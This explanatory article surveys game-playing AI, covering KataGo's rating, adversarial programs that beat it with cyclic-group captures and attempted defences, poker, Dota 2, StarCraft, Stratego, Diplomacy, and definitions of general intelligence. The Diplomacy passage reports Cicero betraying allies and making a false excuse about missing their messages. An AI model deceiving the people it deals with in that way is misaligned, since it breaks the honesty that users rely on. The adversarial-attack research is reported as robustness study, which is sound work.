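Researchers usually compare game programs by their Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess players. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the formula predicts that the higher-rated player will score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game on average, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. After each game, the players' ratings move up or down depending on whether they did better or worse than predicted.

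Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give an example from KataGo, an open-source Go program released in 2019 that learns much as AlphaZero does. They measure its search in "visits", the number of times it goes down the tree before choosing a move. At 4,096 visits, a KataGo network from 2022 was rated about 107 points above a modified network. The formula gives the higher-rated network an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−107/400)) = 1 / 1.54, or 65%, and it won 66% of the games between them. The figures agree closely because the team had estimated the rating gap from games between these two networks.

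On the same scale, the 2022 network's rating was about 5,120, while the highest human rating ever was 3,877. The formula predicts that a human with that rating would beat the network in about one game in 1,300. Nobody has tested this directly. The figure comes from a chain of comparisons in which weaker versions of the program link the strongest ones to human players.

Such a chain works only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C even more easily. A rating system assumes this because it gives each player a single number. That number is based on the player's results against opponents in the pool, most of whom are trying to play good Go. A program can therefore have a weakness that barely lowers its rating if nobody in the pool knows how to exploit it.

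### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Worst-case strength is how well a program does against an opponent chosen to defeat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) measured KataGo's worst-case strength by training a program, called the adversary, solely to beat it.

The adversary started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the goal was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the team to run the network on any position, but they did not need its weights. The adversary first faced early versions of KataGo without search, then later versions, then versions with more and more search.

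The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while a few stray enemy stones still prevented KataGo's territory from counting. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The team then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

The team repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play itself rather than a technicality. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far more search than KataGo needs to be superhuman. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

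The new adversary wins by capturing what Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties one at a time. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it usually plays elsewhere until it is too late.

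Suppose, in a simplified case, that KataGo's ring of 30 stones has six liberties and the small group inside it has three. KataGo needs three moves to capture the small group, while the adversary needs six to capture the ring, so KataGo can safely ignore several moves. But if the ring has only two liberties left when KataGo responds, it is too late. KataGo fills one of the small group's liberties, the adversary fills one of the ring's, KataGo fills another, and the adversary captures all 30 stones. This swings the score by about 60 points, because KataGo loses about 30 points and its opponent gains about 30.

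A beginner would notice the danger, but KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture. More search helps only slowly, because the search uses the network to choose which moves to examine and to estimate who is ahead. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, the search spends little time on the moves that would save it, and it may have to look many moves ahead to reach the capture.

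The adversary is otherwise very bad at Go and loses to amateurs. Under the Elo formula, its win rate against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but its results against amateurs imply a rating below theirs, so no single rating can represent both.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an experienced Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without help from a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start. Other people then used cyclic attacks to beat several other leading Go programs. The weakness therefore isn't limited to KataGo, and an attacker doesn't need access to a program's network to exploit it.

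KataGo had to have some weakness, since perfect play at Go is far beyond any computer. The result was surprising because the weakness took so little effort to find and any amateur could have avoided the mistake.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested three ways to remove the weakness and trained new adversaries against each improved program.

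KataGo's developers had adopted the first defence in December 2022. They started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with cyclic groups, so that KataGo would learn to handle them. A year later, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the improved program and reported in their introduction, without giving a search budget, that its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. In their detailed results, one new adversary won 65% of its games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

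Another adversary induces KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developer, David Wu, added examples of both attacks to the training, and by May 2024 they had almost stopped working. The team then trained another adversary, which builds a larger ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

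For the second defence, the team tried to anticipate new attacks. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth, trained specifically against it, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, won 81% at 512 visits. Its success depended heavily on the search budget, and it won only 4% at 4,096 visits.

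The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, the kind of network that had set records on ImageNet. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might determine whether a group is alive from its immediate surroundings, which fails for large groups. A transformer compares distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid this mistake. The new program played at about the level of top professionals, but an adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

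| Program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
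| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks except the gift attack capture a ring. The variants look much alike to a person, and a player who can defend against one can defend against the others, but KataGo's network seems to learn each variant more or less separately.

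Tseng and colleagues think that self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself meets opponents with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to build a ring and exploit the mistake. This fits the evidence, since the weakness appears in many self-play programs and persisted after the change of network. But this explanation is unproven because the team did not test a strong Go program trained in a different way, and a deeper transformer might do better.

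### How far ahead the programs still are

The defences did make attacks harder. The original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, and none of the new ones did nearly as well against the improved versions of KataGo at the same number of visits. Learning to stop the attacks also took less computing than finding them, by a factor of 18 in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

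There is little later evidence. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to cyclic positions. The newest KataGo network they attacked themselves dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how easily 2026 versions would lose.

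Whether such a program counts as superhuman depends on the standard. Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if there is never a moment when an ordinary skilled player could take over and reliably do much better. KataGo fails this test, because an amateur who took over in time would almost always save the ring. It is clearly superhuman by the usual standard of results against people who play normal Go. The usual standard is the right one for someone who wants a strong opponent or an analysis of a game. Human-robustness matters more when someone has a reason to look for weaknesses.

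In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1. He played with a head start of two stones, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service 信報財經新聞. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out this handicap. In 2012 the program Zen needed a head start of four or five stones against human players.

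The other conditions also favoured Shin. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that Shin had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly, then opened the second with a long, complicated corner sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up.

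Shin also belongs to a generation of professionals who train with Go programs, so the human baseline has moved since 2016. Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Modern professionals keep more of these connected fights open than earlier ones did, so their games are closer to those of Leela Zero, another strong program. This is a change in style rather than strength, and it began around 2008, well before AlphaGo.

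The match still suggests that KataGo is stronger on equal terms. The two-stone head start was worth about 17 points, but Shin won the second game by 4½ points and the third by 11½. KataGo therefore made up part of the head start even in the games it lost.

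## Poker, Dota 2, StarCraft II, Stratego and Diplomacy

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board, take turns and rely on skill alone. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers also built programs for games that involve hidden cards or pieces, luck, split-second control, several opponents or negotiation. These features make it harder to play well and harder to tell who is better. The results range from a decisive win over specialists at two-player poker to expert-level play at Stratego and Diplomacy, where the programs were not shown to beat the best players.

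### What hidden information and extra players change

In poker, the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. If a player bets only with excellent hands, the others will fold whenever that player bets, so a good player also has to bluff, but not too often. In chess, a strong move stays strong even if the opponent knows that the player always makes it.

This is a problem for the kind of search that worked in Go. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the decade's best-known poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, give the example of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first, in secret. Suppose the first player is a program that looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will pick each option a third of the time. All three of its options then have an expected value of zero, so it has no reason not to play rock every time. An opponent who notices this will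 always play paper and win.

Poker programs instead aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (one for each player) in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing at random, with each option equally likely. If a two-player game favours neither side and one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The strategy isn't designed to exploit weak opponents, but in a complicated game people make enough mistakes to lose to it anyway.

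The guarantee does not hold with three or more players. In the Lemonade Stand Game, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them. If each player computes a different equilibrium and takes a point from it, the players will probably be unevenly spaced.

### Regret minimisation

The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus learned by counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play that starts from random play. For each action, the program keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than what the program did. It then chooses actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring actions with negative totals.

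Suppose a program plays rock and loses one point to its opponent's paper. Paper would have tied, one point better, and scissors would have won, two points better. In the next round, the program happens to play scissors and loses to rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of playing it in round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
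| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of playing it in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If both players learn this way, the average of their strategies over all rounds approaches the equilibrium of playing each move one third of the time, though their strategies may keep swinging from round to round.

After a simulated poker hand, the program reviews each decision one player made and calculates what the alternatives would have earned. It can do this because it controls every seat and has access to every player's strategy.

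Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips, has about 10^161 decision points, too many to solve directly. As Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Libratus therefore first solved a simplified game that allowed only certain bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical. For the last of the four betting rounds, it sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups.

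This gave Libratus a rough strategy for the whole game. From the third betting round on, it calculated a more detailed strategy for its current situation, using the exact amount the opponent had bet. In a small version of poker, where the researchers could calculate the worst case, a perfect opponent could win 1.465 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the game) from a program that rounded unfamiliar bets to familiar ones. Calculating a new response instead of rounding reduced this to 0.119 big blinds.

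### Libratus and the problem of luck

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. The professionals shared $200,000, partly according to how well each did. Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in total.

The match had to be this long because luck dominates single hands. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that a result this good would be very unlikely if Libratus were no better than its opponents. That p-value implies a typical error of about 40 thousandths of a big blind in the win rate. After only 1,000 hands, the error would have been about 440 thousandths, three times the lead. These estimates treat the hands as independent, which isn't quite true because players change their approach, but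 the lead is large enough to leave little doubt.

The professionals had a good chance to find weaknesses in Libratus. Poker players normally see only some of their opponents' cards, but at the end of each day the professionals received a log of every hand Libratus had held, as Brown recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues. Libratus also changed overnight, however, as it computed better responses to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

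The professionals struggled most with Libratus's overbets, which were sometimes many times the size of the pot. A player with the second-best possible hand had to decide whether Libratus had the best one or was bluffing. Strong players had mostly avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play. Brown says they have since become much more popular at high stakes.

### Pluribus and six-player poker

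No-limit poker tables usually have six players. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) used Pluribus to play this version, although regret minimisation no longer guarantees an equilibrium with six players. They asked only whether the program could consistently beat professionals.

Pluribus searches only part of the way to the end of a hand. It assumes that each player may then continue in any of four ways, such as folding more often or raising more often, because planning against a single fixed strategy could make its own play exploitable, as in rock-paper-scissors. Before acting, it also works out what it would do with every pair of cards it could hold, so that its bets don't give away the pair it has. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on one server and cost about $144 at cloud prices.

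The researchers tested Pluribus in two formats of 10,000 hands each. In the first, one copy played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. Win rates are again in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Format | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error | p-value |
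|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies (both players) | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Elias only | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson only | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

The researchers needed so few hands only because they removed some of the luck from the score. Suppose Pluribus bets half the time in some situation and folds otherwise, and it estimates that betting is worth +3 and folding −1, for an average of +1. If it happens to bet and wins 5, its adjusted score is 5 − 2 = 3, because the choice to bet was worth 2 more than average. This adjustment averages out to zero, so it doesn't bias the score even if the estimates are poor. The researchers make similar corrections for the cards dealt, but not for people's decisions, because nobody knows how likely each decision was.

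This method reduces the variance about ninefold. Without it, the standard error in the first format would have been roughly 75, larger than the lead, and reaching the same precision would have taken about 90,000 hands.

The evidence is still weaker than for Libratus. The tests were one-sided, so they checked only whether Pluribus was better. A two-sided test would double the first p-value to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. However, the two formats used different hands and different people, and Pluribus came out ahead in both. Combining them gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002. Pluribus was very probably better than these professionals as a group, but the data cannot show whether it was better than the best of them.

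### OpenAI Five at Dota 2

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one "hero" and sees only the parts of the map near their own team. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, makes around 20,000 decisions per hero in a game of about 45 minutes, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

Five copies of one neural network control the five heroes. They learned over ten months of self-play, with 80% of games against the newest version and 20% against older ones. Winning is too rare an event to learn from efficiently, so the program also received rewards for things like collecting gold. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a setting called "team spirit" determined how far the heroes shared these rewards:

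hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 10 and its four teammates earn nothing, the team average is 2. At τ = 0.3 the hero gets 7.6 and each teammate gets 0.6, while at τ = 1 everyone gets 2. τ started low, which made it easier for each hero to learn from its own actions, and increased later in training to encourage teamwork.

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2. Teams chose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and the rules excluded a few items that let a player control several units. Handwritten rules decided what the program's heroes bought. Cutting the hero pool about sevenfold simplified the game by much more than that, because it reduced the number of ways to pick the ten heroes in a match from about 90 trillion to 19,448.

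In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two of three games to the professional team Team Secret, then lost both its games at that year's world championship event. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, having won its previous ten games against professional teams. Twelve wins in a row are very unlikely against equal opponents. The two wins over OG alone would be little evidence, since a team has a one-in-four chance of winning both games against an equal opponent.

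OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. In 3,140 of its wins, the human team had quit early, sometimes before the game properly began. Without these games, the win rate is 99.0%. The 42 losses, to 29 different teams, are more telling than the win rate because the program couldn't learn from its defeats, while people could share what worked. Later in 2019, Brown and Sandholm noted that people had learned to beat the Dota 2 program as they gained experience against it, and suggested that this was because its training did not guarantee an equilibrium strategy.

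A second version of OpenAI Five, trained from scratch in two months with the same method, won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG.

### Speed or strategy

A program can win a real-time game by reacting faster or clicking more precisely, without planning better. OpenAI Five reacted in 167 to 267 milliseconds, averaging 217. In laboratory tests, people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, and they probably take longer during a game. The program also received the game's data directly, so it had all the information visible to its team at once, while a person has to move the camera and click on things to find it.

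Berner and colleagues reply that they wanted to study planning rather than vision, and that drawing the screen for every training game would have taken far too much computation. They do not believe the differences significantly biased the comparison. The versions that lost to professionals in August 2018 reacted about as quickly, so speed alone cannot explain the later wins, though it may still have helped. Commentators noticed that OpenAI Five was unusually good at judging when a badly wounded hero could safely attack, a skill that benefits from exact information.

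The dispute was sharper over StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. In January 2019 DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by 5–0. All ten games used the same map and only one of the game's three races, and the players faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game, which made it hard to learn its habits.

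AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person sees one screenful. Its limit on actions applied over several seconds, so it could save actions for very fast, precise bursts in battle. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar must have won through better decisions, because it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. This is only partly convincing, because an average does not reveal bursts or measure precision. A version that had to use a camera then lost a live game to Komincz, but it had trained for only a week, so the loss does not show how much the wider view had helped.

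In October 2019, DeepMind announced the results of a fairer test. AlphaStar now viewed the game through an in-game camera and had a tighter limit of 22 actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously on the public European ranking ladder, with all three races and no restrictions on the game. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each race and ranked above 99.8% of rated players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

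AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, because random play would almost never find a sensible strategy. It then played in a league that included "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. It still had weaknesses after this, and one human opponent beat it with an unusual army made up only of aircraft.

The October result is good evidence that AlphaStar's strategy was strong, because the program did well without its most obvious physical advantages. It was in the top 0.2% of ranked players, but David Churchill, a computer scientist who organises StarCraft tournaments for programs, thought it was not close to world-champion level.

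### Stratego, from expert to superhuman

Stratego is a turn-based board game with far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. Each side has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 starting hands in Texas hold'em. Search methods like those of Libratus have to consider everything the opponent might hold, which is impossible on this scale.

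DeepMind's DeepNash therefore chose its moves without any search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) demonstrates DeepNash's training method on matching pennies, a simple game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Ordinary self-play tends to cycle, because when the player who wants a match favours heads, the other switches to tails, the first follows, and so on.

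DeepNash dampens these swings by changing the reward to

reward − η log(π / π_ref) + η log(ρ / ρ_ref)

where π is the probability with which the player chose its action, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference strategy, ρ and ρ_ref are the same for the opponent, and η sets the strength of the effect. A player therefore pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than the reference strategy does. In the example, both players start with a reference strategy of 99.9% heads. Learning settles at about 90% heads for one player and 26% for the other. These strategies become the new references, and with further repetitions both players approach 50%.

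In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest website for Stratego, and won 42 of them. This put it third in the site's rankings for both that year and all time. Perolat and colleagues claim only that it reached the level of a human expert, which is what the evidence supports, since two people were still rated higher and the games did not include a match against a world champion.

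*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program called Ataraxos has since won such a match, beating four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to study the program for weaknesses and knew that it would not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. It does use search, but it tries out moves only against likely arrangements generated by a network, not against every possible one. Its training cost a few thousand dollars.

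Programs have also beaten the top players at other games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that the program Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16–4 at Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that another program won 189 of 256 games of Generals.io, an online strategy game, against the player whom the game's community considers the best ever.

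### Cicero and negotiation

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Nobody has to keep a promise, but a player without allies rarely does well. A program that learned only by playing against itself might develop conventions that people would not understand, so Meta trained Cicero partly on records of human games.

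Cicero predicted what the other players would do, chose its own moves and generated messages that fitted its plans. Filters then removed messages that were likely to hurt its position. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans. When it was about to turn on an ally, it often stopped writing. Afterwards it sometimes apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time, an excuse it had probably learned from human games. The excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero used it only once on the same person.

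In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. This result does not support Dharna and colleagues' description of Meta's Diplomacy programs as superhuman, because the league did not test Cicero against the world's best players. The score also depends on how opponents behave. They did not know they were playing a program, and might have trusted it less or joined forces against it if they had.

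### The strongest claim for each system

| System | Human opponents | Games | Restrictions and conditions | Strongest claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Four specialist professionals | 120,000 hands | Two players only | Superhuman at two-player no-limit hold'em, measured against these four |
| Pluribus (2019) | 13 professionals in groups of five; two more playing alone | 10,000 hands in each format | Equal chips at the start of every hand | Better than groups of elite professionals on average |
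| OpenAI Five (2019) | World champions OG; 3,193 public teams | 2; 7,257 | 17 of 117 heroes, some items excluded, scripted purchases | Beat the champions at a restricted game, but some teams found ways to win |
| AlphaStar (January 2019) | Two professionals | 10, plus one loss with a camera | One map and race, view of the whole map | Beat professionals with an advantage in control |
| AlphaStar (October 2019) | Players on the European ladder | 30 with each race for the final version | Camera and limited actions, full game | Top 0.2% of ranked players |
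| DeepNash (2022) | Ranked players on Gravon | 50 | Full game, online | Expert human level |
| Cicero (2022) | 82 players in an online league | 40 | Short negotiation rounds, anonymous play | Top tenth of the league's regular players |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Pim Niemeijer | 20 | Full game, program did not adapt | Superhuman at Stratego, measured against its most decorated player |

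## General methods and general systems

Some systems, such as Libratus in poker and AlphaStar in StarCraft II, could play only one game. Researchers called some of the decade's other systems "general", but they used the word for three different abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

### Three meanings of "general"

A general method is one training procedure that works on many tasks, with a separate system trained for each. A general system is a single trained system that performs many tasks. Some researchers call a system general only if it can learn a new task quickly, with little practice. The table applies all three definitions to AlphaZero, Agent57 and a person who learns a new board game in an hour.

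| | One method for many tasks | One trained system for many tasks | Learns a new task quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes, for chess, shogi and Go | No, each game has its own network | No, it needs millions of games |
| Agent57 | Yes, for 57 Atari games | No, each game has its own network | No, it needs up to 41 years of play |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to a beginner's level |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only about four hours of training because thousands of chips were working in parallel. In nine hours, the program played some 44 million games of chess against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

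The person in the last row also has the advantage of years of experience with other games and the world in general, but after an hour would still lose to AlphaZero at chess every time.

### Legg and Hutter: performance across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that most of them describe an ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They turned this into a formula:

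Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E, and the symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
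- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The formula weights environments because E is infinite, which makes a plain average impossible. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program.

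Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, which already assumes that the simpler rule is the better guess.

Deep Blue scores very badly on this measure. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so the measure gives it a tiny weight, and Deep Blue is useless in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, picks that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The crude learner would lose every game of chess, but it earns some reward in a huge number of simple environments.

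A trained AlphaZero network would also score very low. Agent57's score is less clear because it depends on whether the agent is the trained network or the untrained program. A network trained on Pong can only play Pong. The untrained program might eventually learn a new environment, so it would score higher. Its slow learning would still lower its score a lot, since the total reward in each environment is limited and much of it may be gone before the program has learned anything.

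The weights are the weakest part of the definition. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In a language with a one-symbol command for chess, chess would have a large weight, and Deep Blue might outrank the crude learner. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for simple machines and very capable agents, but had no elegant way to remove it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity, since the environments people care about may well not be the simple ones.

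Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. A tester could estimate the score by generating random programs, running the agent in the environments they describe and averaging the results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

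### Chollet: efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a different definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. In a much simplified form, each task that the system learns to a required standard contributes

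generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the measure averages this over many tasks. Generalisation difficulty is high if the task calls for something that the system's training did not already show it.

If two players reach the same level at a new game, one after an hour of play and the other after 40 years, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent. Superhuman play is therefore no evidence of intelligence until one knows how the system achieved it. AlphaZero reached that level through an enormous amount of practice, and Deep Blue through chess knowledge that its programmers built in.

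Both definitions favour agents that learn from little data, but prior knowledge lowers a system's score only under Chollet's. Legg and Hutter also refused to include limits on computing resources in their measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Having to choose particular tasks also creates a practical difficulty for testers. Chollet chose puzzles for his test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second (for example, "fill every closed shape with red") and applies it to a new grid. *Definitional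 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

The scores partly support this objection. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5%, according to the results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests. It also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025 whose puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of half a minute.

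Part of this gain probably comes from preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the puzzles used numbers in place of colours. The prompt did not include the benchmark's name or the colour each number stood for, yet the model's reasoning used the right colours. The foundation concludes that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on them. This training gives a model a lot of relevant experience, which would count against it under Chollet's definition, but outsiders cannot measure how much experience it has.

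### Gato, one network for 604 tasks

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a network with about 1.2 billion weights. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gato learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Unlike Agent57, Gato used the same weights for every task.

Gato is a transformer, like the language models of the time, and works on sequences of tokens, which for text are numbered word fragments. The team had to put every other kind of data into the same form:

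- Text became word fragments with numbers from 0 to 31,999.
- An image became a series of square patches, 16 pixels wide, in reading order.
- A button press became a whole number.
- A continuous quantity, such as the movement of a robot joint, became one of 1,024 levels between −1 and 1, with numbers from 32,000 upwards. A movement of 0.5 falls on level 768 and becomes token 32,768.

An Atari game became a long sequence that alternated between image patches and button presses. The network learned to predict the next token, but only its predictions of text and actions counted toward the training loss. To play, the program gave the network the latest screen, had it predict the next action and sent that action to the game.

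Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and the expert 100%. The expert was usually a reinforcement learning agent trained on that task alone, so this standard differs from the human baseline. On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 games.

These results make Gato a general system, though a mediocre one at many tasks. It learned by imitating experts, which makes surpassing them hard. The 2022 survey *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* notes that all the recorded behaviour Gato trained on was near-optimal, and that it also needed part of an expert's performance as a prompt when it was tested.

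People disagreed about whether Gato showed transfer, meaning that learning some tasks made it better at others. Nando de Freitas, one of its creators, wrote on Twitter that the game was over and that only scaling up remained. Sceptics replied that one network might simply store hundreds of separate skills.

The experiments don't fully support either side. Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of Gato's initial training, then trained it on a limited number of demonstrations of each. The initial training helped on some of these tasks but not on the Atari game Boxing. When stacking unfamiliar block shapes with a real robot, Gato succeeded in about 50% of attempts, compared with 49% for an earlier network trained only on stacking, so training on hundreds of other tasks made little visible difference.

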